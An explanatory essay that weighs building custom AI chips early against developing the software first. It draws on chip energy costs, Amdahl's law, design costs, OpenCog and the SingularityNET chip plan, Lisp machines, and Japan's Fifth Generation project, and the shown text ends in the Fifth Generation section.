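# Software first or custom hardware first: when to build special chips on the way to human-level AI

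## Why a custom chip can speed up AI, and what it costs

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, would be a computer system able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Anyone who tries to build one must choose the hardware to build it on. Most AI today runs on programmable chips that anyone can buy. At intervals since the 1980s, companies and governments have instead developed special chips for AI, sometimes for one particular AI design. (An AI design is the algorithms and structure of an AI program, often called its architecture. The design of a chip is a separate matter.)

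A custom chip can do more work per second and per unit of electricity than an ordinary chip. But it takes a year or more and often hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and nobody can rewire it afterwards. A team can order one early, hoping that the extra speed will bring human-level AI sooner, or wait until its program works on ordinary machines. The better choice depends partly on where the chip's speed comes from, how long the chip takes to make, and how much of the program it can speed up.

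### One multiplication on four kinds of chip

Much of the computing in modern AI consists of one operation, matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two of them, a computer takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies the entries pair by pair, and adds up the products to get one entry of the result. In a neural network, one table holds the inputs and the other holds the weights, the numbers the network has learned. If both tables have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the result has 16.8 million entries, and each needs 4,096 multiply-and-add steps, for a total of about 69 billion. The steps are identical, and no entry of the result depends on any other.

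A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every laptop, can do this and any other computation. Its designers devote much of the chip to running one sequence of varied instructions quickly, using large caches and circuits that predict the next instruction. A graphics processor (GPU) is also programmable, but does many simple calculations at once. *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (2025) attributes the GPU's advantage over the CPU to this difference in layout, because eight small GPU cores share one unit that fetches instructions, which leaves more room for arithmetic.

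Engineers can rewire an FPGA's circuits after manufacture to suit a particular calculation. A custom chip, or ASIC, has circuits built for one kind of work, and engineers can't change them later. FPGAs are less efficient than fixed circuits, according to PASSLab's course slides.

### Where the speed comes from

When a CPU adds two numbers, it spends most of the energy on fetching the instruction, decoding it and finding the numbers. On an ARM phone processor, adding two 32-bit numbers takes 63 femtojoules, but the complete add instruction takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020, *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*). A circuit that only multiplies matrices needs no instructions, so it avoids nearly all of this overhead.

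A programmable chip can get much of the same saving by doing more work per instruction. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, chief scientist of the leading GPU maker, Nvidia, put the overhead of one GPU instruction at about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for a single multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic with the same overhead. In a 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the overhead on the GPUs Nvidia now ships at about 11%.

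Moving numbers takes more energy than calculating with them. In Dally's 2023 figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic, 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Multiplying two 4,096-wide matrices takes 69 billion steps, and a careless program that fetched both numbers from off the chip at each step would use more than 200 times as much energy for fetching as for arithmetic. But each matrix entry is used in 4,096 multiplications, so a good program or circuit keeps it close and reuses it many times. Some chips do this with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours.

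Shorter numbers also help. A multiplier circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as people do on paper, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules, compared with 3.1 for 32-bit integers. Neural networks tolerate the rounding this requires unusually well, and Nvidia's chips have gone from 32-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones.

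The rest of the gain comes from doing many steps at once. Darwin, an accelerator for DNA analysis that Turakhia and Dally helped to design, takes one clock cycle for a step of its main calculation that takes a CPU 37. It has 4,096 units working side by side, which are in use 98.5% of the time, so on average about 4,034 are busy. Together, they complete about 150,000 (37 × 4,034) times as many steps per clock cycle as the CPU.

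Makers of general processors have since adopted many of these techniques. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026) describes an Intel CPU instruction that performs 16,384 multiply-and-add steps. It reports that on a machine with this instruction, 8-bit matrix multiplication ran at about 22 times the rate of ordinary 64-bit multiplication. In his lecture, Dally estimated that the performance of a single Nvidia GPU had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years. Shorter numbers accounted for a factor of 32, better manufacturing for a factor of only 3, and matrix instructions for much of the rest.

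A custom chip therefore has less to gain over a GPU than the comparison with a CPU suggests. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* estimates that a dedicated chip could be at most 23% more efficient than a GPU at matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, and at most 13% more efficient with 8-bit ones. Dally's employer sells GPUs, and the estimate covers only the multiplication itself. The article acknowledges that a dedicated chip can still outperform a GPU by organising its memory better and leaving out circuits that AI never uses.

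No chip can use less energy than the arithmetic itself requires. *Exstill* (2026) measured this minimum at 0.89 millijoules per token (a word or piece of a word) for one language model. Chip designers can only approach the minimum, but an AI design that reaches the same quality with less arithmetic lowers it.

Better software can make a program thousands of times faster on the same machine. Schardl (2023) timed the 4,096-wide matrix multiplication on one computer in an MIT lecture, *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, almost six hours, and a C version took 1,156 seconds. Reordering the loops cut the time to 178 seconds, changing compiler settings cut it to 55, and using all the processor's cores cut it to 3. Splitting the matrices into blocks and using the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at a time, brought it down to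 0.39 seconds. The final program was 53,000 times faster than the Python one and reached 42% of the machine's theoretical peak. Any speedup quoted for a custom chip should therefore specify which kind of program the chip was compared with.

### From specification to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, divides chip design into 13 stages. The first is a specification of the chip's purpose, required speed, power limit and maximum cost. Architects then split the chip into blocks and decide how much memory and arithmetic hardware it will have. For an AI chip, this is where assumptions about the AI design enter the hardware. A language model producing text one token at a time can keep a chip's memory busy while most of its multipliers sit idle, and a bad ratio of memory to arithmetic is hard to correct at any later stage.

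Engineers next write the circuit design as code, which specifies what happens at every tick of the chip's clock. Other engineers verify the code by simulating millions of random inputs and by mathematical proof. Verification takes up to 70% of the whole effort, because a missed error means another manufacturing run. Meanwhile, programmers start on the chip's software, using FPGAs that imitate the unfinished chip. Design software turns the code into a layout of gates and wires, and after the last checks the team sends that layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Changes after tape-out are slow and costly. The factory makes a mask for each layer of the chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, likens these masks to stencils. Fabrication then takes three to four months.

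The first chips made from a new design usually have faults. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits from an alarming number, but Wong and colleagues also write that the first version rarely goes into production. Each new version adds months and often requires another set of masks.

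Even a faultless chip is of little use without its own software. It needs a compiler, which translates an AI program into a form the chip can run, and kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a model efficiently on that chip. A new chip also starts without the tuning that makes this software fast. According to Dally's lecture, six months of software tuning alone made Nvidia's H100 GPU 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard benchmark.

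### Time and money

*Design Conductor* (2026) estimates that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. The paper presents an AI agent that designs chips, so its authors have some reason to stress how slow and expensive the usual way is. Other estimates are both higher and lower. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the consultancy IBS's estimate for a large chip in the 2-nanometre process, one of the newest (smaller numbers mean newer processes). Software accounts for $314 million of the $725 million, and verification for $154 million.

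Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* argues that such totals tend to be too high. Between 2014 and 2018, IBS cut its own estimate for the 16-nanometre generation from about $310 million to $106 million. A similar cut would bring its $542 million estimate for a 5-nanometre chip down to about $280 million. Hardly any team starts from scratch, either; most reuse or license large parts of earlier chips. As a rough cross-check, Dally said in his lecture that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years of effort, which comes to $600 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. A few hundred million dollars therefore seems a fair working figure for an advanced AI chip, though the actual cost could be much higher or lower.

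The masks are a small part of this cost. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates them at over $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts them at $2–3 million on the much older 28-nanometre process. All these sums are one-time engineering costs, the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so whether they pay off depends heavily on how many chips are made.

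The time needed to develop a custom chip may be falling faster than the cost. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño, its first inference chip, took nine months from initial design to tape-out (inference means running a finished model to answer requests). That is at the fast end of the range, and it doesn't include fabrication. The agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* designed an inference accelerator in 80 hours, but it put the design on an FPGA, which needs no tape-out. Such agents can shorten the design stages, but fabrication still takes months.

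### Amdahl's law

If a custom chip multiplies matrices 100 times as fast as the old machine, the whole program will speed up by less than that, because it also does work the chip doesn't speed up, such as loading data or running ordinary code between the multiplications. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit in 1967.

Let the original run take one unit of time. Call p the share of that time which the chip can accelerate, and s the factor by which it does so. The untouched part still takes 1 − p. The accelerated part shrinks to p/s. The speedup S of the whole program is the old time divided by the new:

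S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the chip accelerates 80% of the running time 100-fold, the new running time is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original, and the overall speedup S is about 4.8. A 100-hour job would take 20.8 hours, and even with an infinitely fast chip it would still take 20. For the whole program to run 50 times as fast, the 100-fold chip would have to accelerate about 99% of the original running time.

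The share p depends on the program, so a new AI design can change it. If researchers move to a design that spends only half its time on the accelerated operation, the same chip speeds it up by a factor of 2.

Darwin's designers could make DNA alignment 150,000 times faster in hardware, but existing software spent little time on alignment and most of its time on a filtering step limited by main memory. Special hardware for the unchanged software would have made it only 4 or 5 times faster. The designers instead changed the algorithm so that it spent 200 times less time filtering and did 560 times more alignment, and the whole program ran over 200 times faster. They could do this because the task was well understood and they could check that the new method found matches at least as well as the old one.

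### Two strategies and two uses of speed

Nobody can yet specify in that way what a human-level AI has to compute. A team following the *software-first strategy* therefore develops and tests its AI design on hardware anyone can buy, and orders custom hardware only once a prototype works. A team following the *hardware-first strategy* builds custom hardware before anyone has shown that the AI design for it works. The choice between them depends on whether the lack of custom hardware is what prevents teams from developing a working design.

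In *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, James (2020) leans towards hardware. He objects that engineers treat the AI chip only as an accelerator when it could be the primary building block of general intelligence. He also argues that software alone cannot make a generally intelligent system compact and energy-efficient. His example is a robot footballer, which has to think quickly on little power.

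Critics of custom chips point to how long they take to make. Semiconductor Engineering's *When To Expect Domain-Specific AI Chips*, written about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, notes that a single custom chip often takes longer than that to produce, by which time AI developers may have moved on. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek's V3 model, which used a different form of attention (the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another). He says a chip with the older form wired in could not have adapted. But Russell Klein of Siemens argues in the same article that a company with a chip made for one job stays ahead until its rivals have built their own.

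Klein and Dally are partly talking about different uses of speed, which can make a known AI design cheaper to run or help researchers find a design that works. When the design is known, the operations are settled, p is measurable, and every request the chip processes helps repay its cost. James's points about size and energy are also good reasons to put a working mind on a chip, but weaker reasons to expect that the chip will help researchers learn how the mind should work. Researchers who are still looking for a design want speed just as much, but they change the program from one experiment to the next, so a chip that fits one idea may be useless for the next.

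The history of neural networks is a better argument for the hardware side than the one James makes. By Dally's account, the algorithms behind today's neural networks existed in the 1980s and large enough datasets existed by the late 2000s, but computing power was missing. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom, on just two Nvidia GPUs. So hardware can hold back the search. But those GPUs were programmable chips sold to the general public for graphics and scientific computing, and the researchers had not ordered a custom chip.

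However, researchers who test every idea on a GPU will tend to keep the ideas that run well on a GPU. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. When a listener in Singapore raised the hardware lottery, Dally replied that Nvidia considers it "a very good thing". But it is a worry for a software-first team, because a design that needs a very different machine could look like a failure on every chip the team can buy.

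## OpenCog: software first, chips later

OpenCog is an open-source project to build human-level AI, led by the researcher Ben Goertzel. It stores much of its knowledge as a graph, which is a set of items and the links between them, and runs several kinds of program on that graph, including some for logical reasoning and learning. Goertzel and his colleagues later rebuilt the system as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language. For more than a decade, Goertzel held that the software had to come before any special chips.

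In 2009 Goertzel told the interviewer Sander Olson that the main problem was software and algorithms. In 2013 he told Olson that optimised hardware might at least double the rate of progress, but that software was still the limit. By 2020 he thought custom chips might bring a speedup of 10 to 100 times, but he still put software first.

A chip that runs programs 100 times as fast may only double the pace of research, because researchers also spend time on work the chip doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for programs to run and the other half thinking, writing code and working out why the last run failed. The 100-fold chip then makes their research 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, times as fast, and a 10-fold chip makes it 1.82 times as fast. If they wait only a fifth of the time, even the 100-fold chip speeds up their research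 by just 25%. These figures assume that they run the same experiments as before. With a faster machine they would also try some that used to be too slow, so the real gain could be larger.

### Why graph searches run badly on a GPU

The items in a graph are called nodes. One node might stand for Paris and another for France, with a link between them for "is the capital of". OpenCog uses a more general structure, a metagraph, in which a link can join more than two nodes or point to another link. The system can therefore store information about a statement, such as how certain it is.

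Suppose a program has to find everyone who works for a company based in Paris. It starts at the Paris node and follows the links to companies based there, then from each company to its employees. Breadth-first search visits all the companies before it looks at any employees. Depth-first search goes from the first company to its first employee, and on as far as the links lead, before it comes back for the next employee.

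When a GPU multiplies matrices, it reuses each number many times after fetching it. A search may follow a link once and never use it again, so almost every step requires another slow read from memory. The links a search needs are also scattered, while memory delivers neighbouring bytes in blocks. If a block holds 32 bytes and the program needs one 8-byte link, three-quarters of the block is wasted.

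The amount of work also varies from node to node. GPU cores that share an instruction unit have to do the same step at the same time. If seven cores in a group of eight each handle a node with 10 links and the eighth handles a node with 80, the group needs 80 steps. In that time the eight cores could have followed 640 links, but there are only 150 to follow, so they're idle 77% of the time. Programmers can reduce this waste by splitting up the large nodes, though splitting them also takes time. Depth-first search is even harder to speed up, because each step depends on where the last one led.

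A custom chip could avoid some of these problems, and Dally's energy figures allow a rough estimate of the savings. If following one link on a CPU takes four instructions at 250 picojoules each and one read from off-chip memory at 640, it uses about 1,640 picojoules. A circuit that eliminated the instructions would still need the 640-picojoule read, so it would cut energy use by a factor of only 2.6. If the chip also held the graph in its own large memory, at 50 picojoules a read, the factor would be about 33.

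That is within Goertzel's range of 10 to 100, but most of the gain comes from moving the memory closer. A graph with a billion 8-byte links takes up 8 gigabytes, much more than most chips can hold. The estimate also mixes figures from different processors, and it is for energy use, so speed may not improve by exactly the same factor.

### The argument for waiting

The software-first argument has four premises:

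1. The right circuits depend on the AI design.
2. The AI design is still changing.
3. Ordinary hardware is good enough to build and test a prototype.
4. A working prototype will attract the money for custom chips.

If all four are true, a team loses little by waiting, and a team that orders chips early will probably pay for the wrong ones.

OpenCog is evidence that the right circuits depend on the AI design, since a grid of multipliers suits a neural network but does almost nothing for a graph search. People who favour early hardware reply that most candidate designs have more in common than this example suggests. Neural networks and many methods of reasoning with probabilities spend most of their time adding up weighted numbers, so a chip for weighted sums would be useful whichever won. This was a good prediction for neural networks, but it left out designs like OpenCog's. Even for neural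 networks, most researchers never had to order their own chips, because GPU makers could put circuits for weighted sums into programmable ones.

OpenCog's design was still changing 14 years after Goertzel's first interview with Olson. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on the rebuilt system, offers a "rough description" of the approach. If Goertzel had ordered circuits in 2009 for the old system's particular reasoning methods, they might well have been useless for the new one. Circuits for plain graph search would have been more likely to remain useful, because both versions search graphs.

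It is much less clear that ordinary hardware is good enough for a prototype. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss (2002) claimed that "given the right design, current hardware/ software technology is adequate" for building practical AGI systems. The prototype he was developing at his company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., ran on a single ordinary PC with a 2-gigahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Even without tuning, it could process several complex patterns per second against a store of well over a million features.

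Voss deliberately kept the demands on the hardware low. The prototype worked with coarse data and very limited senses, because Voss reasoned that deaf, blind and severely paralysed people can be highly intelligent. It lived in a two-dimensional virtual world, which saved the time and money that robots would have required. Voss aimed first for roughly animal-level intelligence, and expected language and abstract thought to need only modest additions. In one planned test, the system would learn what a secure building normally looks like, scan it at low resolution, and look more closely when something seemed wrong. Work on commercial performance would proceed separately.

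A prototype like this can show whether the parts of a design work together, but not what the design would do with a thousand times as much data. Voss planned to address scaling only in theory. At the prototype's ratio of memory to features, a billion features would have needed up to about 500 gigabytes.

Some designs work well only at large scale. A team in the 1980s that judged AI designs by small prototypes on one PC might well have rejected neural networks.

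*OpenCog Hyperon* also concedes that the project began when hardware and data were too scarce for rapid experiments, so progress came largely from conceptual work. This suggests that ordinary machines were not good enough, but it is weaker evidence that the team needed custom chips, because more or faster ordinary machines would also have helped. Still, OpenCog benefited less than neural networks from progress in ordinary hardware, because the lower-precision numbers and matrix instructions that made GPUs so much faster do little for graph search.

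The last premise, that a working prototype attracts money, is plausible, but OpenCog has not tested it because it has not produced a human-level prototype. Some AI designs may also look unimpressive until they run on hardware that suits them. Such a design could never attract the money for its hardware, so a team that strictly followed the software-first rule would never build the chip. OpenCog might be a design of this kind, but on a slow machine these designs are hard to tell from bad ones.

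### The case for starting on hardware early

The AI researcher Itamar Arel disagreed with Goertzel's order of work. In 2009 he envisioned software and custom circuits advancing together. A team that works this way learns early which operations take the most time, and can adjust the algorithm and the circuits to fit each other. It also doesn't have to wait another year or more for a chip once the prototype works.

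Turakhia and Dally's work on Darwin, the DNA accelerator, shows how much a team can gain by changing software and hardware together. But they knew exactly what the program had to compute. When a team doesn't know that, joint development is safest on FPGAs, because every change to a custom chip requires another manufacturing run.

Other advocates of early hardware have estimated that general processors are about 10,000 times less efficient than custom chips for the algorithms human-level AI is likely to need. A gain of that size is a little over 13 doublings, so if ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, a team would have to wait more than 26 years to get it by buying new machines.

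A 10,000-fold gain over a CPU is not unreasonable for simple arithmetic, given the 4,000-fold overhead of an add instruction on a phone processor. But Dally, Turakhia and Han expect a gain of no more than 23% over a GPU for matrix multiplication. The rough estimate for graph searches, 33-fold, is also far below 10,000. The claim therefore depends on comparing a custom chip with a CPU, which AI researchers have mostly stopped using for heavy work.

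Advocates of early hardware also argued, correctly, that learning programs tolerate noise, so exact arithmetic wastes transistors. Programmable chips have since gained much of the same benefit by using numbers with fewer bits.

Sceptics object that the more flexible an algorithm is, the less it gains from hard-wiring. A system that learns as freely as a person might have to change how it works in ways that a fixed circuit doesn't allow. Supporters of custom hardware can reasonably reply that a circuit can fix the learning rule without fixing what the system learns. A neural network's weights change as it learns, but the rule for changing them can stay the same. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, also seems to use much the same basic circuit for sight, hearing and abstract thought.

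Engineers have to know the learning rule before they can build it into a chip. While researchers are still improving the rule, each improvement requires either a new chip or a return to ordinary processors. Hardly any team could afford a series of new chips, since each costs a few hundred million dollars. If chips were cheap, supporters of custom hardware could rightly say that a better rule is simply a reason to build a better chip.

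Hardware supporters also expect algorithms to improve quickly at first and then run out of large gains, so that most further progress has to come from hardware. This may well be true of many problems, but it justifies building custom chips early only if the algorithms for human-level AI are already close to running out of large gains. A project that had to rebuild its whole system was probably not close to that point.

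### The "AGI board"

SingularityNET, an AI organisation that Goertzel heads, later planned special hardware. Silicon Semiconductor's *SingularityNET and Simuli.ai partner* describes SingularityNET's agreement with the hardware company Simuli.ai to develop a Metagraph Pattern Matching Chip, with breadth-first and depth-first search built into its circuits.

The partners planned to combine it with Simuli's existing Hypervector Chip on an "AGI board". A hypervector is a very long list of numbers that stands for a single item, and a chip can compare or combine two such lists by doing many simple operations at once. TrueAGI, a SingularityNET spin-off, would use the board to sell AI services to businesses.

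In his statement on the agreement, which Information Age's *AGI hardware in progress to speed up development of artificial general intelligence* also reports, Goertzel still said that the core of the problem was finding the right architectures and algorithms. But he added that on unsuitable hardware, even excellent algorithms would be too slow for practical use. He expected methods he and his colleagues had worked on for decades to finally "show their stuff".

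This is much closer to the hardware-first view than what he said in earlier interviews. It implies that some of OpenCog's methods had looked weak because they ran on the wrong machines. Rachel St.Clair, Simuli's chief executive, likewise expected the hardware to make systems such as Hyperon faster to develop as well as cheaper to run.

By the usual definition this was a hardware-first plan, since nobody had shown that Hyperon could reach human-level intelligence. It was fairly cautious, though, because breadth-first and depth-first search are standard methods that almost any graph-based AI can use. Goertzel's team could therefore have changed Hyperon's reasoning methods without making the chip useless. The larger risk was that neural networks would outperform graph-based AI as a whole.

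The announcement promised more than a search chip can deliver. According to Silicon Semiconductor, putting the two algorithms on one chip would produce AI that performs tasks better than is currently possible. Any computer can already run both algorithms, so the chip would only make them faster. That would lead to better AI only if slow searches were holding the system back. Neither Silicon Semiconductor nor Information Age gives an expected speedup, a cost or a delivery date.

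There seems to be no public report of a finished board as of late 2026. LA Weekly's *Rachel St. Clair and Simuli Combine Human Mind with Hyperdimensional Computing*, an admiring profile, says Simuli's "hyperdimensional AI" will be fully released in 2027. It describes a system that computes directly on compressed data and uses fewer bits, so it runs faster on less power. That product would be part of Simuli's own line of work, and its release wouldn't by itself mean that the search chip exists.

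### Forecasts and funding

OpenCog did not meet the forecast of human-level AI by 2025. In 2026, the best-known claims that such AI had arrived concerned OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. After its release in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals without instructions. The score rose to 99.9% when the software connecting the model to the test preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

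A forecast of 2025 for human-level AI now looks less far-fetched for the whole field than for OpenCog, whether or not Astra counts as human-level. The project was right that software would matter a great deal, but the AI design that got furthest was a neural network running on hardware that suited it. Neural networks may simply be better, or graph-based AI may have lost partly because nobody built a good machine for it, as Hooker's idea of the hardware lottery suggests. OpenCog's history is compatible with both explanations.

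OpenCog is also a poor test of the software-first strategy, because the project had so little money. A larger budget for programmers or ordinary machines might have helped without any custom chip. Goertzel also didn't turn down an affordable chip to concentrate on software. With $10 million, for example, a project could pay for 50 person-years of programming at $200,000 each, or for a thirtieth of a $300 million chip. An older manufacturing process would make the chip much cheaper, but the masks alone could still cost about $2.5 million, before paying engineers to design it.

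## Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the 1980s, several American companies and the Japanese government built custom AI hardware, which OpenCog never got. The hardware was for symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules that people can read. A medical program, for example, might contain the symbols *fever* and *infection* and a rule that links them. The best-known commercial form of AI at the time was the expert system, a program that applies many such rules to one specialised subject. American researchers wrote most of the early expert systems in the programming language Lisp.

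### Why ordinary computers ran Lisp badly

Lisp stores most things as lists. Each link in a list holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the rest of the list. A variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, and a program can create new lists at any time. A garbage collector finds objects the program no longer uses and frees their memory. These features suit researchers who don't yet know what their program will need, because they don't have to fix types and sizes in advance.

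Before a Lisp system adds two values, it has to check that both are numbers and what kind each is. In a language like Fortran, the compiler determines this before the program runs, so processors designed for such languages had no circuits for the check. On these processors, a Lisp compiler had to add several instructions to separate each value from its type and test the type. Programmers could turn the checks off for speed, but then a faulty program might treat the address of a list as a number and continue with a wrong result.

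Memory was another problem. On the PDP-10, a computer popular with AI researchers in the 1970s, each link of a list fitted into one 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each address. A program could therefore address only 262,144 places in memory, too few for a large expert system. Researchers also had to share the machine, and at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory 15 people used one with a 1-megahertz processor and 2 megabytes of memory, according to Dan Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*.

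In the summer of 1974, Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway started work at MIT on a computer for "the next generation of artificial intelligence research", as Knight put it in his thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*. The machine gave each user a whole processor, with instructions designed for Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces one of Knight's comparisons, in which a short factorial function took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine.

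### What the Symbolics 3600 did in hardware

Knight, Holloway, Weinreb and others founded the company Symbolics in 1980 to sell such machines. *Symbolics Architecture*, by another founder, David Moon (1987), describes the company's 3600 series. Every word of memory has 36 bits, including a tag that gives the type of its contents. An integer has a 32-bit value and a 2-bit tag, while most other objects have a 28-bit address and a 6-bit tag. The remaining two bits can mark that the next item of a list is in the next word or that the list ends here, so a list of two items takes two words instead of four.

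When the machine carries out an Add instruction, it fetches the two values and adds them as if they were integers, while a separate circuit checks their tags. If both values are integers, the machine keeps the sum, and the whole instruction takes one clock cycle. Otherwise it discards the sum and switches to a slower routine for the types it found. The check therefore takes no extra time in the common case, though the tags increase memory use by about 10%.

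Tags also help with garbage collection, because the collector must distinguish addresses from numbers to find the objects still in use. Moon's *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System* describes a collector that works in small steps while the program runs. It copies the objects still in use to a new area, then frees the old one. It concentrates on recently created objects, since most of those soon become useless. Because objects move during execution, the system must detect every address that still points to the old area. The 3600 had circuits to help with this, whereas an ordinary processor needs extra instructions.

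### Speed and price

The computer scientist Richard Gabriel timed dozens of Lisp systems between 1981 and 1984. The results in Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985) include these processor times for a Symbolics 3600 and a Sun workstation, a single-user computer with an ordinary Motorola processor:

| Benchmark | Main work | Symbolics 3600 | Sun | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
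| Tak | Calling functions | 0.60 s | 1.44 s | 2.4 |
| Boyer | Proving a theorem | 11.99 s | 31.26 s | 2.6 |
| Browse | Searching a database, as an expert system does | 30.80 s | 61.94 s | 2.0 |
| Destructive | Rearranging lists | 3.03 s | 7.46 s | 2.5 |

An optional unit that fetched instructions in advance increased the 3600's lead to a factor of about 3, far below the 10,000 that some advocates of custom chips have hoped for. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Lisp machine. In similar tests that Moon cites, the ordinary computers ran with their error checks turned off, while the Symbolics machine made every check. But Moon also reports that a VAX, a widely used computer from DEC, ran a Fortran benchmark 1.8 times as fast as a Symbolics machine with a similar cycle time.

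In Gabriel's results, speed also depended heavily on the compiler. One model of VAX took 21.3 seconds to run the Boyer benchmark with one version of Lisp and 46.8 seconds with another. The choice of software made about as much difference as the choice between a Sun and a Lisp machine. Over the four years of the study, programmers made some Lisp systems two or three times as fast overall.

Symbolics machines cost about $100,000. Graylin and colleagues put this at perhaps five times the price of a DEC machine, without specifying the model. At that ratio, a machine two or three times as fast does only about half as much computing per dollar. But customers were also paying for the programming environment, which let them stop a running program, correct it and resume it. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed that this made Lisp programmers 10 times as productive. He had a commercial interest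 in saying so, but if a programmer cost $80,000 a year, even doubling that person's output would have repaid an $80,000 difference in price within a year.

### How workstations caught up

Moon acknowledged in 1987 that ordinary processors would always be "a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because their makers sold so many more of them. If processors doubled in speed every two years, a two-year lead would make ordinary processors twice as fast, cancelling most of the gain from the special design. Moon replied that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost, and that the software on Lisp machines would also stay a couple of years ahead.

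The Lisp machines' advantage shrank as programmers found ways to imitate tags on ordinary processors. *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing* (Ragharan and Galant, 1992) describes the method used by the company Lucid. If every object in memory starts at a multiple of eight bytes, the last three bits of its address are always zero, so the system can use them for a tag. Small integers are shifted to the left to make room for the tag. With a shift of two places and a tag of two zero bits, for example, 3 is stored as 12 and 5 as 20. Ordinary addition gives 32, which stands for 8, so the processor doesn't have to remove the tags and put them back. Sun's SPARC processor also had special instructions for tagged numbers.

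Programmers could also declare the types of their variables, which let the compiler omit many checks. On a DEC 8800, declarations alone made a Lisp version of a numerical benchmark 4.2 times as fast.

Ragharan and Galant, who worked at NASA, ran several of Gabriel's benchmarks on newer computers. The Boyer benchmark took 25.5 seconds of processor time on a Symbolics 3675, 11.3 on a Compaq personal computer with an Intel 386 processor and 5.9 on a Sun-4 workstation. Ragharan and Galant did not intend the timings as a ranking, and a different set-up can change the result a good deal. In Gabriel's tests, a Symbolics 3600 with the instruction-fetching unit had run Boyer in 9.4 seconds, slightly faster than the Compaq, but the Sun-4 was still 1.6 times as fast as that. On Triangle, a benchmark that mostly looks up items in arrays, the 3675 took 126 seconds and the Compaq 331. Special hardware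 was still useful for some jobs, but few customers would pay several times as much for it.

Symbolics' income from products fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company went bankrupt a few years later. It had tried making its own Lisp chip to plug into a Macintosh, but according to Weinreb, it later gave up competing with the big chip makers and sold a plug-in board with a fast general-purpose processor from DEC.

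### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its Fifth Generation project at a conference in October 1981, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its budget at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

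The Fifth Generation project chose logic programming, a European style of programming, over the Lisp that American researchers used. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the system searches for a proof. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the system looks for Ann's children and then for their children. Each time it matches a goal to a rule, it makes one logical inference.

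This style seemed to suit both AI and parallel hardware. Expert systems already consisted largely of rules, and a proof can be split into parts that run at the same time. Once the system has found Ann's children, for example, a different processor can look for each child's children. The project therefore planned parallel inference machines, computers with hundreds of processors designed to run logic programs. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000.

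A speedup of 1,000 to 10,000 times had to come mostly from using many processors at once, and Amdahl's law also applies to parallel processing. If just 1% of a program's work has to happen one step after another, 1,000 processors make the program only about 91 times as fast (1 / (0.01 + 0.00099)).

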